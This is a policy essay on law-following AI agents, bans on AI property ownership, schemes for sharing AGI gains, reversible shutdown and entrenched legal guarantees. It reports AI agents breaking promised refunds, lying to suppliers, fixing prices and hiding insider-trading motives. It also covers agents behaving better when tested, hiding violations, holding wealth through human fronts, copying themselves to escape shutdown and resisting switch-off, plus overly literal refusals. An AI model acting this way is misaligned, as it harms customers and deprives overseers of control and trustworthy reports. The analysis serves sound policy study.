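Suppose an agent built in California runs on a computer in Ireland and gets an order from a customer in Singapore to sell the Leeds couple's shares. The sale might be legal in one of these places and illegal in another. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list several laws the agent could follow, including those of the place where it operates, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. The agent could work out which applies from location data, the terms of any contract and an up-to-date database of each country's rules. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which law it follows. If users could choose, a dishonest one would pick the country whose laws protected pensioners least.

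The law of a single country can also be unclear. If an AI agent relied on its own judgment, it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule instead. The agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, since neither would make the action legal. Prediction also helps little with rules that never come before a court, such as many of those that bind the American president's officials.

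The approach could give judges a lot of power. A human registrar who misunderstands a ruling might wrongly remove one family from the land register, but a million agents following the same mistaken ruling could remove families across the country by the next morning. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over the law governing these agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country, so that no single judge could change how all the agents behave.

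Agents could also obey the law too strictly. Scholars at the August 2025 workshop in Cambridge noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators write some rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time. An agent that applied every rule literally might refuse to help the couple sell their house because their garden fence was five centimetres too tall.

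### What models do when breaking a rule pays

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and answer complaints. It is told to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

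Claude made some of this money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund for an expired snack and then decided not to send it. It falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which is usually illegal between real companies.

An older experiment tested a more serious crime, insider trading. In 2023 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had GPT-4 act as a share trader under pressure to make money and gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

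These results are worrying because nobody told either model to break a rule. But "whatever it takes" comes close to inviting rule-breaking, and Andon Labs saw signs that Claude had detected that it was in a simulation. Companies have since released many newer models. The experiments show that a capable model can behave like a henchman, but not how often today's models would do so with real money. Companies have also disclosed real incidents in which agents exceeded their authority.

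Kolt reports that researchers have built tests for insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations, and that simply telling an agent to obey the law sometimes improves its behaviour. Companies could easily give that instruction. In early 2026, however, obeying the law was not among the absolute limits in the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's conduct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that governments could in principle require every such document to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could be about the law.

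Passing a test is weak evidence that an agent will obey the law when it performs a great many tasks. Suppose an agent breaks the law once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks would find no violations about 61 per cent of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), but the agent would commit about 1,000 violations a day if it were given a million daily tasks. Tests are even less reliable if agents recognise them and behave better than usual, as some already do. Kolt also expects that very capable agents will be able to hide violations from people. Other AI systems might catch these violations, but people would then have to trust those systems.

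### Obeying a law that has changed

Even an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would protect people only as long as the law did. It would refuse to help a burglar take a couple's house, but if Parliament passed an Act taking the house without compensation, the agent would have no legal reason to refuse to evict them. It might evict them more reliably than human bailiffs, some of whom might stay at home or warn the neighbours. Making machines obey the law would prevent illegal resistance to a bad government as well as theft.

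Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment, the wider field that includes law-following AI, a "lower bound", and want developers to combine it with other ways of making AI safe. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that agents may need to do some of their own moral reasoning. They prefer law to values mainly because elected legislatures make law, whereas a few companies choose the values in their products. This argument is good as long as legislators still answer to voters. Hanson also preferred law to values, but a machine that follows the law in effect follows the values of whoever writes the law.

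AI systems increasingly help write the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed an ordinance about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation plan to use AI to draft rules. He worries that agents with influence over the laws that apply to them could make those laws more lenient. This could happen even if the agents don't conspire, because an agent drafting a bill and an agent advising the judge are likely to share biases if they run on the same underlying model.

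AI-written law might also become impossible for people to follow. Rules could change faster than anyone could read them, or demand more care than a human can take. For example, a statute might let people keep a house only if they monitored 10,000 fire and flood risks every hour. It would apply equally to everyone and take nothing from anyone who complied. Machines would comply easily, but the couple could not, and they would lose their home to an agent that was following the law.

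AI agents could do harm even while obeying today's laws. Kolt describes billions of small decisions that are each harmless and legal but destructive together. He also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". The AI might find loopholes that people never noticed. Law-following AI therefore does little to preserve the rules, and someone would still have to keep them favourable to people.

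### Forbidding machines to own property

Lawmakers could try to keep a rule that only people, and companies that people own, may own things. Several American states have moved in this direction by denying AI legal personhood, and Ohio's bill would forbid AI systems to own anything. A ban would stop AI systems from saving their earnings and slowly overtaking human owners. They could not legally outbid the couple's grandchildren to buy a house in an AI's name, or fund a political campaign from their own bank accounts. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, a ban would also remove an important reason for AI systems to keep the peace.

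Kolt shares some of the worries behind a ban. He compares AI systems to companies, which have sometimes used their legal rights to shape the law for antisocial ends, and thinks that giving AI broad rights could similarly backfire on people. A ban would also keep more options open, because legislators could lift it later. If they start by letting AI systems own property, taking that property away would be expropriation and might start the conflict they feared.

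A ban would be easy to get around, however. Websites such as Rent-A-Human already let AI agents hire people to do things in the physical world, and Kolt notes that agents could use human helpers to get around their lack of standing in court. They could hold property the same way. An agent might pay a man in Hull £500 a month to keep a warehouse in his name and follow its instructions. The register would list him as the owner. The agent couldn't sue him if he sold the warehouse and kept the money, but it could spread its property among thousands of people and accept some losses. If the property earned 20 per cent a year and dishonest helpers stole 5 per cent of the year-end total, the agent's wealth would still grow by 14 per cent a year (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14).

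A company would be a more convenient front. Its shareholders could all be human while AI systems chose its investments, kept its profits in the business and decided how it lobbied. This would comply with the ban, but people would own the company in little more than name. Lawmakers could also require human directors, make companies report who really controls them, and punish people who act as fronts. But a human director would still be a front if he approved a thousand decisions a day without understanding them.

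Human police could probably enforce a ban on AI agents holding wealth if the agents were few and clumsy. They would need other AI systems to trace the money if the agents were many and capable, so the ban would depend on those systems following the law. It would also have to hold in every important country, because an agent could keep its wealth wherever the law allowed. A ban therefore seems more useful for buying time than as a permanent defence.

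### A share in the machines

Even if only people could own things, most would own very little. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals for sharing the gains from AGI by how much control over capital each would give people. Their most extreme scheme is hypothetical, and they include it partly to show what the principle implies.

| Scheme | What people get | What they have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
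| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | The owners' continued willingness to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | The state's willingness to tax and pay |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state's willingness to pass them on |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them | Courts and company managers |
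| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down or destroy | Access to a switch that works |

A sovereign wealth fund has some advantages over cash. As a shareholder, the state can vote on how a company behaves and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives individuals the same rights directly, so a later government that wanted to stop the payments would have to take people's shares, tax the income or change company law.

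The state could also give people money and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho note several arguments against relying on this. People used to earning wages might save too little. Spreading ownership might also protect everyone, including people who don't care about owning shares, from a few very powerful owners. And a large public fund could invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

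The kill switches are meant to replace strikes. If robots did all the work, people who could switch some of them off would regain part of the power that workers once had. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that fitting switches to vital equipment would carry immense risks. But the switches address enforcement more directly than the other schemes do, because people could use them without needing a judge.

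People's power to switch off machines could fade quickly if the law covered only existing ones. Suppose the stock of machines doubles every year and none of the new ones have off switches. After five years, people could switch off only about 3 per cent of the total. Legislators would have to require switches on new machines as well, and someone would have to inspect the factories.

All of these schemes except philanthropy protect people by changing who owns things or who receives the income. Suppose a law required every large company to issue new shares each year equal to 2 per cent of its existing ones and give them to a public fund. After 20 years, the fund would own about a third of each company (1 − 1/1.02²⁰ ≈ 0.33). A family without savings would gain a great deal. The Leeds couple's pension fund would own a smaller part of each company, but the couple would recover some of that loss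 through the public fund. A billionaire would lose far more than he got back, and could fairly call this expropriation.

A constitution that guaranteed full compensation for every such loss would make the scheme nearly useless, because the state would have to pay for the shares it gave away. Someone who wants universal basic capital therefore can't also want every existing holding to be untouchable. The scheme needs courts and company law to keep working, and a legislature that can still override rich owners. Trammell and Ho urge people to remember that these options are available, at least until some of them start to become politically impossible.

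### Rights for AI, with an off-switch

Some people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, oppose rights for AI because they could make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could give AI systems rights and still allow them to be switched off. Companies already have legal rights, and the state can dissolve them. The problem arises only if the law recognises an AI system as a natural person, with a right to go on existing.

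Their answer depends on the difference between a kill-switch, which destroys the system, and an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights and current state so that it can later resume where it stopped. Suspension restricts the system's liberty without ending its existence. Courts already let governments restrict people's liberty to protect the public, for example by quarantining them or holding them before trial. A court would weigh the system's liberty against people's right to life and safety, and the system would be entitled to a fair procedure with regular reviews.

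They don't think any current AI system qualifies as a natural person, and they don't recommend building one that would. To qualify, a system might need to reason, have a lasting identity, be conscious or have feelings, and be able to keep promises. They suggest that a system with no regard for morality probably wouldn't qualify, so the law wouldn't prevent people from switching it off, although the system would presumably resist.

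Making shutdown reversible could reduce the danger of war in Salib and Goldstein's model, where an AI gets nothing if it lets people switch it off and 1,000 if it fights back. If a restart would return it to a peaceful life worth 3,000, the AI would do better to submit as long as it thought the chance of a restart was above one in three. It would have to trust people a good deal, because it couldn't check on them while it was off. Reversible shutdown also wouldn't change the 5,000 the AI could gain by attacking people who had left it alone.

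People can use an off-switch only while they can reach it. A system that had copied itself to computers in another country could keep running after one copy was shut down. Alexander and Simon focus on what the law should permit, but a court order permitting people to suspend a system doesn't give them the ability to do it. The proposal would be most useful early on, when it could help keep people from becoming the weaker party.

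It also protects people's lives better than their property because, as Alexander and Simon note, fundamental rights take precedence over property rights in human rights law. If an AI were recognised as a legal person and its existence were at stake, its lawyers could use the same principle against human owners. Alexander and Simon mention that its right to exist might include a right to the energy it needs, although they don't necessarily endorse this. A court might then have to divide scarce electricity between such systems and people, even if people owned the power station.

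### Guarantees that are hard to repeal

Legislators could protect people better by entrenching a few guarantees, such as a home, enough electricity to live on and a fixed share of national income. They would have to decide how hard the guarantees should be to change. Suppose that once every ten years somebody proposes a change that would help people, and somebody else proposes one that would harm them. The chances of success here are invented.

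| Votes needed | Chance that a helpful change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes | Helpful changes in a century, on average | Chance of no harmful change in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 80% | 20% | 8 | 11% |
| Two-thirds | 40% | 5% | 4 | 60% |
| No change allowed | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

A simple majority rule lets people fix most problems but almost certainly lets through a harmful change within a century. A two-thirds rule is much safer but blocks half of the improvements that a simple majority would have passed. If companies run by AI paid for enough lobbying to raise the chance of a harmful change passing from 5 to 20 per cent, the two-thirds rule would be no safer than a simple majority and would still block those improvements.

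Public ownership schemes face the same difficulty. A legislature that can give every family shares by an ordinary vote can take them back the same way. It could make taking them back harder than giving them. The US Constitution does something similar for federal judges, whose pay Congress can raise but can't cut while they stay in office. Likewise, a simple majority could be enough to raise a guaranteed income, while cutting it would require two-thirds. The law would have to define the income as a share of national income rather than a sum of money, or inflation could reduce its value without any vote.

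A one-way rule can fail to protect people if the legislators who write it misjudge which direction of change is better. For example, a rule that allowed each household's electricity supply to increase but never decrease could harm people if hospitals needed the power. Legislators would also have to protect the definition of "person". If a later law counted each copy of an AI system as a person, the copies could claim most of a national payment even though no one had repealed the guarantee.

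Legislators could go further and require companies to build AI systems that refuse to violate the guarantees even if Parliament repeals them. A government then couldn't use those systems to evict the couple. But the systems would also preserve the legislators' mistakes. Machines built in 1860 to enforce every existing American property right, regardless of later changes in the law, would have kept nearly four million people in slavery. Developers could leave themselves a way to retrain the systems, but whoever controlled that process could then remove the guarantees.

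A safer compromise might be to entrench a few basic guarantees and leave the details of ownership to ordinary law. Legislators would still have to decide when to do this. They have the most power to bind AI systems now, when they know least about what people will need. If they wait to learn more, they may lose that power.
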